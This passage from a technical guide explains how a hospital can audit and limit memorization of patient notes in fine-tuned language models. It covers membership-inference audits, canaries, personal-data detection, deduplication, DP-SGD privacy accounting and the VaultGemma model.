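Suppose the test flags the canary in 5% of the models trained with it and 0.1% of those trained without it, and δ is negligible. The ratio is 50, so ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the developer has a proof that ε is at most 2, the proof or the program must contain a mistake. Someone may have forgotten to add the noise.

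That conclusion holds only if the two rates are exact, and an auditor has to estimate them. Suppose the 5% and the 0.1% come from 50 flags in 1,000 models trained with the canary and one flag in 1,000 models trained without it. With only one false alarm, the estimate of the false-positive rate is very uncertain. At 95% confidence, that rate could be as high as 0.56% and the true-positive rate as low as 3.7%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 1.9. That bound would no longer justify the suspicion about the developer's proof.

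Small audits also can't reveal large values of ε. With 1,000 models in each group, even a test that made no mistakes would support a lower bound of only about 5.6. A low bound, such as ε ≥ 0.5, doesn't show that training was private, since a better attack might have separated the two groups more clearly.

### Auditing in a single run

Most developers can't train 2,000 models to check one. A shortcut is to plant many canaries in one model and treat each as a separate trial, which people did before anyone had shown it to be valid. Because the canaries share a model, their results aren't independent, so the usual statistical methods, which assume independent trials, don't apply.

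*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proved that a version of the shortcut works. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training once, the auditor scores every canary for membership, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and skips those in the middle. The auditor then counts the correct guesses.

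If δ is zero, the auditor can't expect to do better than someone who is right about each canary with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), independently of the others. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the estimate is ε = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. After allowing for luck, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. A positive δ adds a small correction.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, with a proven guarantee that ε was at most 4. Their audit gave a lower bound of 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The auditor could see the parameters at every step of training for this result, but an auditor can also run the audit with only the finished model.

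The true ε could be between 1.8 and 4, and part of the gap may come from the audit itself. The limit on correct guesses is exact for a simple private procedure that randomly flips each answer with a fixed probability, but DP-SGD adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method doesn't reach the true value for Gaussian noise even with carefully tuned settings.

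Later work tries to get better estimates from a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant from 2024 in which the auditor arranges the canaries in sets, puts one from each set into the training data, and then has to guess which one was included. Its developers report better estimates than when a separate coin flip decides whether to include each canary. A lucky guess is much less likely with 100 canaries to choose from than with a coin flip, so each correct guess can be stronger evidence of leakage.

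If the hospital flips a separate coin for each planted note, the audit tests only the privacy guarantee for individual notes. To test the guarantee for individual patients, the hospital should invent patients with as many notes as real patients have, and flip one coin for each invented patient.

### Choosing an audit

The right test depends mainly on what the hospital wants to claim:

| Claim to test | What the tester needs | Extra training | Suitable audit |
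|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can't tell whether a given note was used | Token probabilities and randomly withheld notes | Dozens to hundreds of models | LiRA, with the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
| A supplier did not train on our notes | Token probabilities, matched notes that the supplier never had, a similar reference model | None if a good reference exists | Paired test on the whole collection |
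| The model does not retain unique codes or numbers | Permission to add records before training; token probabilities | None | Canary exposure |
| Our private training keeps ε below the stated limit | Control over which canaries go in; scores from the model | None beyond the planned run | One-run audit |

LiRA can be practical for small jobs, even though it looks prohibitive in this table. If fine-tuning takes two hours, 64 shadow models take 128 hours on one machine, which is feasible for a hospital before a release. The gains also shrink as models are added, and Hayes and colleagues improved the AUC by only 0.2% when they went from 128 reference models to 256. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with any precision, the hospital would need several thousand withheld notes, because with 999 a single score sets the threshold.

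Between releases, a developer can track the ratio of a model's average loss on unseen data to its average loss on training data, which takes less compute than the full LiRA test. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. A rise in the ratio after a change to the training settings is a reason to run the full test. A low ratio is less informative because it is based on averages. Carlini and colleagues found that one set of image models generalized better than another but was easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

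Some of these options are available only before training starts. Testers can't plant a canary in a finished model, and if every note went into the training file, there are no withheld notes to compare with. A hospital that buys a finished tool may have even fewer options. If the supplier's interface returns text without probabilities, the tester can't compute the scores these audits rely on and will have to use extraction tests or ask the supplier to run the audit.

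## Removing personal data and duplicates before training

A hospital that finds a leak after training has to fix the data and train again, so cleaning the data first saves work. The best order is to leave out sources the tool doesn't need, find and remove or replace the identifiers in what remains, remove duplicates, then train and repeat the extraction and membership tests.

Leaving out a source is the most reliable step, because a model can't memorize text that isn't in its training file, while the later steps depend on software that makes mistakes. A tool that drafts discharge letters doesn't need psychotherapy notes, or the page header with each patient's name, address and record number. A script can drop a header field without recognizing what is in it.

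### How a detector finds personal data

The simplest detectors search for patterns, such as the @ in an email address. Names have no fixed format, and "Rose" or "Grant" may be a name or an ordinary word, so newer detectors use a trained model that takes the surrounding text into account.

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe a detector that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It gives every token one of 33 labels. One label means "background", or nothing to remove. The other 32 combine eight kinds of data (names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords) with four positions (beginning, inside, end, or a single token). In "Ines Halvorsen has hepatitis C", "Ines" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Halvorsen" the label for the end of one. A further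 step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that a name that begins also ends. Users can adjust this step to miss less personal data at the price of more false alarms.

The filter leaves "has hepatitis C" in the note. It often keeps details that aren't strongly linked to a person, and this is by design. If the note adds that the patient is the only ferry pilot on a small island, her neighbors could identify her even after all identifiers are removed. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommend human review for sensitive text such as medical records.

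### What 98% recall leaves behind

Recall is the share of the personal data that a detector finds. The filter's recall is 98% on its main benchmark, so it would miss 2%, or 200,000, of ten million items of personal data. It misses far more on other text. The table applies the recall figures from de Bourcy and colleagues, all measured on synthetic text, to the same ten million items.

| Test text | Recall | Items missed in ten million |
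|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 98.0% | 200,000 |
| Medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 2,050,000 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on 10% of the training examples | 96.0% | 400,000 |
| Short sentences with a clue before the item ("my landline number: …") | 86.3% | 1,370,000 |
| The same items with the clue after them | 70.5% | 2,950,000 |
| The same items with no clue | 58.4% | 4,160,000 |

The 98% is a share of tokens, not of whole items. If the filter missed tokens at random, it would completely cover a five-token address only about 90% of the time (0.98^5). Its misses probably cluster, which is better for most patients but worse for a few, because a filter that doesn't recognize an unusual surname may miss it in every note.

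*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an outside test, reports lower figures. It counted an item as found only if the filter marked its exact boundaries. Recall was 85% on a general benchmark, 82% on medical questions and 49% on English financial documents, where the filter missed items such as employers' names. Names and addresses were the hardest to detect. On the medical questions, only 32% of what the filter flagged matched the dataset's labels. Those labels cover only the person asking the question, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably real details about other people.

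GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, found 95% of the items in the same medical text. But to use such a model through an outside service, the hospital would have to send out notes that still contain personal data, and providers and resellers of these services have leaked prompts.

Unlike someone cleaning web pages, the hospital already has every patient's name, birth date and address in its records system, so after running the detector it can search each patient's notes for those exact strings. This search will still miss misspellings and relatives' names, so staff should also mark up a random sample by hand and measure recall on it. If they find 1,000 items and the detector missed 20 of them, the true miss rate is plausibly between 1.2% and 3.1%, or 120,000 to 310,000 items in ten million.

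### Placeholders or realistic substitutes

After finding a name, the software can replace it with a placeholder such as "[NAME]" or with an invented name. Placeholders are simple, but they make missed names easy to spot. If the rest of the note is full of placeholders, a remaining "Halvorsen" must be real. A missed name is much harder to spot among invented ones. A model trained on text with invented names also learns to write normal letters, without brackets.

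Substitutes take more care, because "Ines Halvorsen" and "Mrs Halvorsen" must become the same invented person within a note, and dates must all shift by the same amount so that a six-week course of treatment still lasts six weeks. If a patient has the same invented name in all her notes, anyone who recognizes the ferry pilot in one of them can find the rest. Fresh substitutes in each note seem the better choice for a letter-drafting tool. Neither method makes the model less likely to memorize a name that the detector missed, and neither hides a patient whose circumstances identify her.

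### Removing duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, describe one method for exact copies and one for near-copies.

The exact method finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the software joins all the text and sorts every ending of it alphabetically. For the text "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Endings that start alike are next to each other in the list, as "ana" and "anana" are, so a single pass finds all the repeated passages.

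The other method finds documents that share a template but differ in a few words. It lists every run of five words in each document and estimates the Jaccard index s, which is the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, it picks out a pair as a possible match with probability

1 − (1 − s^20)^450

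This is 99.5% for s = 0.8, 30% for s = 0.7 and 0.04% for s = 0.5. A slower comparison of the full texts then confirms or rejects each possible match.

The formula also shows why the hospital should remove identifiers before duplicates. Suppose two 104-word notes follow the same template, so each has 100 runs of five words. They differ only in four widely spaced words: the surname, street, birth year and phone number. Each difference changes five runs, so the notes share 80 of 120 different runs, s is 0.67, and the software picks them out only 13% of the time. Replacing the four words with placeholders makes the notes identical. Realistic substitutes would make them differ again, so the hospital should remove duplicates from the version with placeholders and insert the substitutes afterwards.

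The classic evidence for removing duplicates is several years old and comes from web text. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a standard dataset. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates made models produce memorized text about a tenth as often, without making their predictions worse. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If that relationship is a power law, its exponent is 3, so halving the number of copies would cut reproduction to an eighth.

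Kandpal and colleagues also reported that the methods then available for detecting memorized text did little better than chance on sequences that occurred once in the training data. This finding is less reassuring now that Banaei and colleagues have used a well-matched reference model to measure the effect of a single exposure.

Both methods can miss the repetition that matters most in a hospital. "Ines Halvorsen has hepatitis C" is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the exact method would ignore it even if doctors had pasted it into ten notes. The other method might also miss it if the rest of the notes differ too much. Lowering the threshold would delete harmless stock phrases such as "no known allergies". A better search would look for short sentences that recur within one patient's notes but not in anyone else's.

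### Training on generated notes instead

The hospital could also train on synthetic notes written by another model. If that model never had access to the hospital's records, its notes can't leak them, but they may not resemble what the hospital's doctors write. The hospital might fine-tune that model on real notes to make its output more realistic, but the model can then memorize the real notes and copy them into the synthetic ones.

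Lee and colleagues found that over 1% of the tokens a model wrote without a prompt belonged to passages copied word for word from its training data. Barmina and colleagues also measured unprompted copying, further evidence that generated text isn't necessarily new. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Meeus and colleagues have used canaries to audit this kind of leakage. The hospital could do the same by planting invented patients among the real notes and searching the generated ones for them. It should also search for real names and long matching passages. Even if these searches find nothing, a reworded note may still contain a combination of age, job and illness that fits only one person.

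### Memorization in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small and sensitive, and training usually makes several passes over them. Even if deduplication removes a second copy of Halvorsen's note, five passes still use the remaining copy five times.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented job applications, student essays containing personal details, and clinical cases with made-up patient identifiers. Models memorized more when the dataset was smaller or when the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was higher. Memorization kept rising after the loss on held-out records reached its minimum. Stopping training at that minimum, known as early stopping, prevented much of the memorization but not all of it.

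Early stopping protects rare details least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples had a random four-digit number as the correct answer, and that number appeared nowhere in the input. When the researchers trained on those 20 examples alone, the held-out loss was lowest after a single pass. When they trained on the full set, the 1,980 ordinary examples kept the average loss falling for several more passes, and the model kept memorizing the 20 numbers during those passes. Much the same can happen with a rare diagnosis in a file of routine blood-pressure notes, so a healthy average loss is little indication of whether the model has memorized it.

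Limiting the number of parameters that fine-tuning can change may reduce memorization a little. *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024), a thesis that used medical text, found that memorization rose with the number of parameters added for fine-tuning, but more slowly as that number grew.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need anyone to label the personal data. They divide the records into two halves, train a reference model on one half, and train the final model on the other with a penalty. If the final model gives the correct token probability p and the reference gives it p_ref, the loss for that token is

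−log p + w · max(0, log p − log p_ref)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, the log p terms cancel as soon as p exceeds p_ref, and training no longer pushes the probability up. After "Halvorsen has", the final model might give "hepatitis" a probability of 0.9 and the reference 0.001, a difference of ln(900), or 6.8. After "denies chest", both might give "pain" 0.95, so the penalty is zero and ordinary learning continues.

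In the developers' tests, this brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss in performance. The method has no formal guarantee, nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who adapts to it, and the final model is trained on only half the records. A hospital would also have to put all of a patient's notes in the same half. Otherwise the reference model could learn Halvorsen's diagnosis too, and the penalty would not apply.

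#### Names that occur only in the inputs

A letter-drafting tool typically trains on notes as inputs and letters as target outputs, and a name can appear in a note but not in the letter. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models memorize such names. One dataset contained 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich, and the task was to write each patient's follow-up plan. The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, then counted how often it completed the name correctly.

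The study compared ordinary fine-tuning with four mitigations: training with differential privacy, regularization, unlearning and preference training. Regularization penalized the model during training for predicting known names, and unlearning reduced its scores for known names afterwards. Preference training taught it to favor text with the names masked over the same text with the names left in. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. Figures with ± are the average and standard deviation over several runs.

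| Method | Task score | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (one run) | 0.523 | 25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 ± 5.5 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 ± 4.4 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 ± 5.9 |
| Regularization (one run) | 0.677 | 6,841 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorization by only about 40%, which matches the fall from 45.6 to 27.3. But the model got 25 names right before any fine-tuning, presumably by guessing common names from their first letters. Differential privacy, unlearning and preference training each removed most of what fine-tuning had added to that baseline. The results vary too much between runs to rank the three. Regularization performed very badly, with 6,841 hits, although these came from only 142 different names.

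The results also depend on model size. In single runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, preference training reduced the hits from 48 to 3, while there were 50 with differential privacy.

How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack recovered it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the learning rate was ten times as high. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kandpal and colleagues, because they counted repeated passages that their models were learning to predict, whereas a name in a header doesn't help a model write a follow-up plan.

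#### Redacting the note but not the letter

*Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, shows that incomplete redaction can make memorization worse. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' messages and include a four-digit reference code in each response. When the customer's message also contained the code, the code's median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the code was replaced with "[redacted]" in the message but left in the target response, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

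The model can lower its loss by copying the code if it is visible, but when the code is hidden, the model has to link it to something else in the message, such as the customer's name.

A detector with 98% recall can create the same problem by accident. Suppose 100,000 patients' birth dates each appear once in a note and once in the matching letter, and the detector misses 2% of them independently in each place. It will remove the date from the note but leave it in the letter for 0.98 × 0.02, or 1.96%, of patients. Those 1,960 patients might have been safer with no redaction. The hospital can prevent most of these cases by searching the letter for every string that the software replaced in the note. When the hospital tests the model, it should leave the birth date out of the prompt, because a model that can read the date may copy it.

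### Removing the most exposed records

After a membership audit, the hospital might want to delete the notes that scored worst and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tried this with 50,000 labeled photographs. They used LiRA to find the 5,000 most exposed, removed them and retrained. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had identified 1.5% of the members before the removal. If the remaining photographs had stayed as safe as before, that share would have fallen to 0.1%. It fell only to 0.6%, because some photographs that had been safe were now exposed.

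Removing 5,000 photographs at random didn't produce the effect, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. The researchers' explanation is that unusual records make similar ones less exposed. If two patients have the same rare disease and the hospital deletes one patient's note, the other note becomes the only one of its kind. The effect was quite local. For ten photographs whose exposure had risen sharply, removing just 25 well-chosen neighbors produced more than half the increase from removing all 5,000. Removing photographs in 50 smaller rounds, with a new ranking each time, gave almost the same result as removing all 5,000 at once.

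Removing duplicates also exposed some photographs, because a remaining copy had made it hard for the attack to tell whether the original was in the training data. This is less of a worry for text pasted between one patient's notes, if those notes are either all included in the training file or all left out. Two copies then leave a stronger trace than one, so removing the extra copy helps.

Removal still cut the attack's success by more than half, and the experiment measured membership inference on image classifiers, not text extraction from language models. Even so, the result means that a note's low score applies only to the dataset and model the hospital tested. If 50 patients withdraw their records, the hospital should retrain the model and retest all the remaining notes, including those that looked safe before. Adding data can also affect the exposure of other records. In *Unmasking the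 Secret Code*, adding frequently repeated canaries to the training data of a model that reads screenshots raised the median exposure of codes that appeared only once from 4.11 to 6.99.

The withheld notes that serve as controls need the same cleaning as the training notes, or the two sets won't be comparable. The detector may delete canaries, so the hospital can plant one set before cleaning to test the detector and another set afterwards to test the model. If the remaining notes still score badly after a round or two of removal, deleting more is unlikely to solve the problem, and the hospital should consider DP-SGD.

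## Training with differential privacy

A detector removes only the details it recognizes, and the ferry pilot's neighbors could identify her from details that no detector would flag. DP-SGD limits how much each whole note can influence the model, so nobody has to decide in advance which words are private. However, it requires far more computation during training and usually makes the model less accurate. How well it protects a patient also depends on several settings that a label such as "trained with differential privacy" leaves out.

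### One update

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of notes, averages their gradients and changes the parameters accordingly. Nothing limits the size of any one gradient. A note that the model predicts badly, perhaps because it describes a rare disease, can change the parameters much more than a routine note.

DP-SGD limits that pull and then hides what remains of it under random noise:

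1. The software draws a batch at random. Every note has the same small chance of selection, independently of the others, so the size of the batch varies a little.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each note in the batch.
3. It measures the norm of each gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks the gradient until its norm is C. Engineers call this clipping.
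4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides by the expected batch size B and updates the parameters with the result.

If g_i is the gradient of note i and z is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, the result is

g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σC·z)

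Suppose the model has only two parameters and the gradient of Ines Halvorsen's note is (3, 4). Its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. With a clipping limit of C = 1, the software multiplies the gradient by 0.2 and gets (0.6, 0.8), with a norm of 1. A routine note with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5, so the software leaves its gradient unchanged. In a batch of 1,000, Halvorsen's note can move the average by at most 0.001, however large its gradient was before clipping. With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average also has a standard deviation of 0.001.

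An attacker who sees this noisy average and knows every other note in the batch can subtract the other notes' gradients. This leaves either noise alone or, if the software used her note, noise plus a shift of 0.001 in a direction he can work out. If a fair coin decided whether her note was used, his best guess would be right 69% of the time.

Differentially private training clips the gradients and adds noise before updating the parameters, so the update can use any standard rule. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use Adam, a common rule that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

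### Adding up the privacy loss

Training takes hundreds or thousands of updates, and each can reveal a little more about Halvorsen's note. Keeping track of the total is called privacy accounting. The simplest method is to add up the ε of every update, which gives a valid but usually very pessimistic limit. If her note was used in 100 updates, an attacker could average them to shrink the noise by a factor of √100, or 10. He would then learn as much as he would from one update with a tenth of the noise. His knowledge therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, more slowly than simple addition implies.

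Random batches slow it further. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 notes and uses batches of about 1,000, so that 100 updates make one pass. If the software went through the notes in an order the attacker knew, he could look at the one update that might include Halvorsen's note and be right 69% of the time. With random batches he doesn't know where to look. Let q be the chance that a note is in a given batch (here 1%) and T the number of updates. A standard argument from information theory limits his chance of guessing correctly to

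1/2 + √(T · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / 8)

With σ = 1, the figure is 54.6% after one pass and 60.4% after five, even for an attacker who sees every noisy update. An attacker who sees only the finished model can't do better.

This formula describes average success, but ε must also cover rare outcomes that reveal a lot despite the noise. Developers therefore use accounting software to compute ε for a chosen δ from the noise level, batch size, number of records and number of updates.

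The software's answer is valid only if the training program draws its batches as the calculation assumes. Many training programs instead shuffle the data once and work through it in order. Google's engineers started with uniform batches when building VaultGemma, a privately trained language model, then switched to random selection because it gave the best guarantee for the least noise (Sinha and McKenna, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Random selection produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the hardware, so the engineers padded small batches and trimmed large ones.

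Nothing computed from the trained model can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the notes again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls such computation "data-independent". If the hospital trains ten trial models on the same notes to find a good learning rate, all ten runs count towards the privacy loss, including the nine it throws away. An extra pass over the notes without noise, to improve the letters, would void the guarantee.

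### What counts as one record

The software clips the gradient of each record, which could be a sequence (a fixed length of text), a document or all of one person's data. What counts as one record is called the unit of privacy, and this choice can matter more than the value of ε.

Suppose training guarantees ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, and Halvorsen's data is in five sequences. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the dataset without one of her sequences, and so on to D₅, which contains none of them. Applying the definition of differential privacy five times gives

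Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e² · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ
≤ e² · (e² · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ
≤ …
≤ e¹⁰ · Pr[M(D₅) ∈ S] + (1 + e² + e⁴ + e⁶ + e⁸) · δ

Her ε is therefore 10. The sum in brackets is about 3,400, so her δ rises to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000 for Halvorsen, compared with 7.4 for one sequence. An attacker guessing whether the developers used her data could be right up to 99.995% of the time without contradicting the guarantee, compared with 88.1% for one sequence. A calculation specific to five sequences might give a lower ε, but without one, a developer can't claim less than 10.

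The hospital can treat each patient, rather than each note, as one record. The software then draws patients at random, computes one gradient from all of a patient's notes and clips it, so Halvorsen's ten notes have no more influence than another patient's single note. However, this leaves fewer records to average over. If the 100,000 notes came from 20,000 patients, a 1% sample would contain about 200 patients instead of 1,000 notes, and the same noise multiplier would leave five times as much noise in the average.

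Choosing the unit of protection takes similar care outside medicine. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes fine-tuning a code-completion model on private code to adapt it to a particular user or project. A guarantee for each file would protect a password that appears in one file better than a trade secret that appears throughout a project.

Even a privacy guarantee for each patient can fail to protect someone whose information appears in other patients' records. If notes about Halvorsen's sister and her two children all mention Halvorsen's hepatitis, removing Halvorsen's own file would still leave her diagnosis in three other people's records.

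### Judging a claim

Differential privacy does not support absolute guarantees. The US standards institute NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that no one can re-identify a person in the database. In March 2025, NIST completed its advice on assessing such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The public draft (Near and Darais, 2023) arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top, and the correctness of the algorithm, security, access control and how the organization collects data lower down. Each part depends on the ones beneath it, and the draft recommends checking all of them.

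Near and Darais report a consensus that ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. They note that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that the higher values did not always protect people meaningfully in experiments.

A given ε also protects Halvorsen better when the secret is hard to guess without her data. With ε = 2, training on her note can raise the chance that a model states her diagnosis from 10% to as much as 74%. If the secret is a random eight-digit record number, the chance can rise only from 1 in 100 million to about 7 in 100 million.

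The second number, δ, should be well below one divided by the number of records. A program that published each note in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignored it, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 100,000 notes and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish one note on average. DP-SGD doesn't behave like this, but a guarantee with a δ that large would allow it.

Two suppliers' values of ε are comparable only if they use the same δ and protect the same unit, such as a sentence or a patient. For a patient with 200 sentences in the file, ε = 1 per sentence guarantees only ε = 200, which is much weaker protection than ε = 4 per patient.

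Near and Darais also warn that a leak of the raw data cancels the guarantee entirely, so an open storage folder would undo the protection from the noise. They compare differential privacy with cryptography, where small programming mistakes can be disastrous, and advise people to use existing libraries. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes one such library, which includes tools for clipping, noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing. The hospital should still audit the finished program with planted records, since someone could pass the library the wrong number of patients.

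### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Those sequences don't correspond to people, or even to documents. The software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. A short document that ended up in seven sequences therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 14. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply facts that occur in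 many. They add that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever it is clear which data belongs to whom.

The informal description is probably fair for a single sequence. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, and each batch contained about 518,000 of them. With the reported noise multiplier of 0.61 and 100,000 updates, the formula for average success gives an upper limit of about 52% for an attacker. The limit from ε = 2 alone is much higher, at 88%, because ε has to hold even for events as rare as one in ten billion.

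The developers also tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. It produced no exact matches, and no near matches that differed by up to 10%. Earlier Gemma models, all trained without differential privacy, had each reproduced a detectable amount of their training data. If the samples were representative, no matches in a million would mean a true rate below about 3 in a million for this kind of prompt. The test can't rule out memorization that other prompts might reveal, but the mathematical guarantee applies to any prompt.

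The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
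| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 is well ahead. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most in factual recall, as expected from a method that suppresses anything the model sees only a few times. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between the two models, because VaultGemma follows the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

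In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma, Gemma 3 and GPT-2 write encyclopedia articles, then used software to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. The Wikipedia articles dated from after GPT-2's release, so GPT-2 could not have trained on them, but VaultGemma probably had. This seems to have given VaultGemma no advantage on science topics. On AI topics, 43.2% of its claims were correct, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

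There is no sign of a larger privately pre-trained model since VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma for this purpose in September 2026. A list of Google Research posts through July 2026 includes work on unlearning and on the private analysis of chatbot use, but no successor to VaultGemma. This is weak evidence, because a company could have trained one without announcing it.

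### The cost in computation and data

To measure how private training scales, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They then used accounting software to predict the best combination of model size, batch size and number of updates for a given budget. Learning depends most on the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size when C = 1.

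Batch size matters because the noise added to each parameter is divided by it. The total norm of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, a batch of 1,000 and σ = 1, the noise norm is 0.001 × √1,000,000,000, or about 32, while clipping keeps the norm of the average gradient at or below 1. Training can still work because the useful part of the gradient points in a similar direction over many updates and the noise does not, but it is slow. With VaultGemma's batch size and noise multiplier, the noise norm falls to about 0.04.

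Batches that large require a great deal of computing power. Google used 2,048 chips, each of which processed 64 rounds of four sequences per update. VaultGemma was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per parameter. The usual rule for non-private models is 20 tokens per parameter, although developers often exceed it for small models. McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter is typical for values of ε between 1 and 10.

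Private training therefore favors small models. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model in the study had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, extra computation stopped helping at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Further gains would require more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. For a billion-parameter model, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

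These results come from models that fill in missing words rather than write text. The VaultGemma team revised the method for its own model and predicted the final loss to within 1%. This is good evidence for the approach at that size, but nobody has tested it on a much larger model trained with differential privacy.

Even a very weak guarantee changes the best balance between data and model size. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, that balance was still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. Such large values may still be useful, because earlier experiments found that even higher ones can block attempts to reconstruct training records.

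### Private fine-tuning on a public model

A hospital with too few patient notes to pre-train a model with DP-SGD can take a model that somebody else has pre-trained on web text and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. Critics object that calling such a model differentially private overstates its privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, who credit the argument to Tramèr and colleagues, point out that the model may already have memorized personal data from the web, which private fine-tuning doesn't erase. The argument is correct, though they have an interest in making it because it also supports their own model, VaultGemma.

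The hospital can reply that it only claims to protect its patients' notes, and that protection holds whatever the original model contains, as long as the notes were not also in the pre-training data. If the original model is public, an attacker can extract the web data from it directly and gains little from the hospital's version. But a patient who finds her details in a letter from the hospital's tool is unlikely to care which stage of training they came from. The hospital should therefore describe the tool as "fine-tuned with differential privacy on our notes", state ε, δ and the unit, and run extraction tests on the original model as well.

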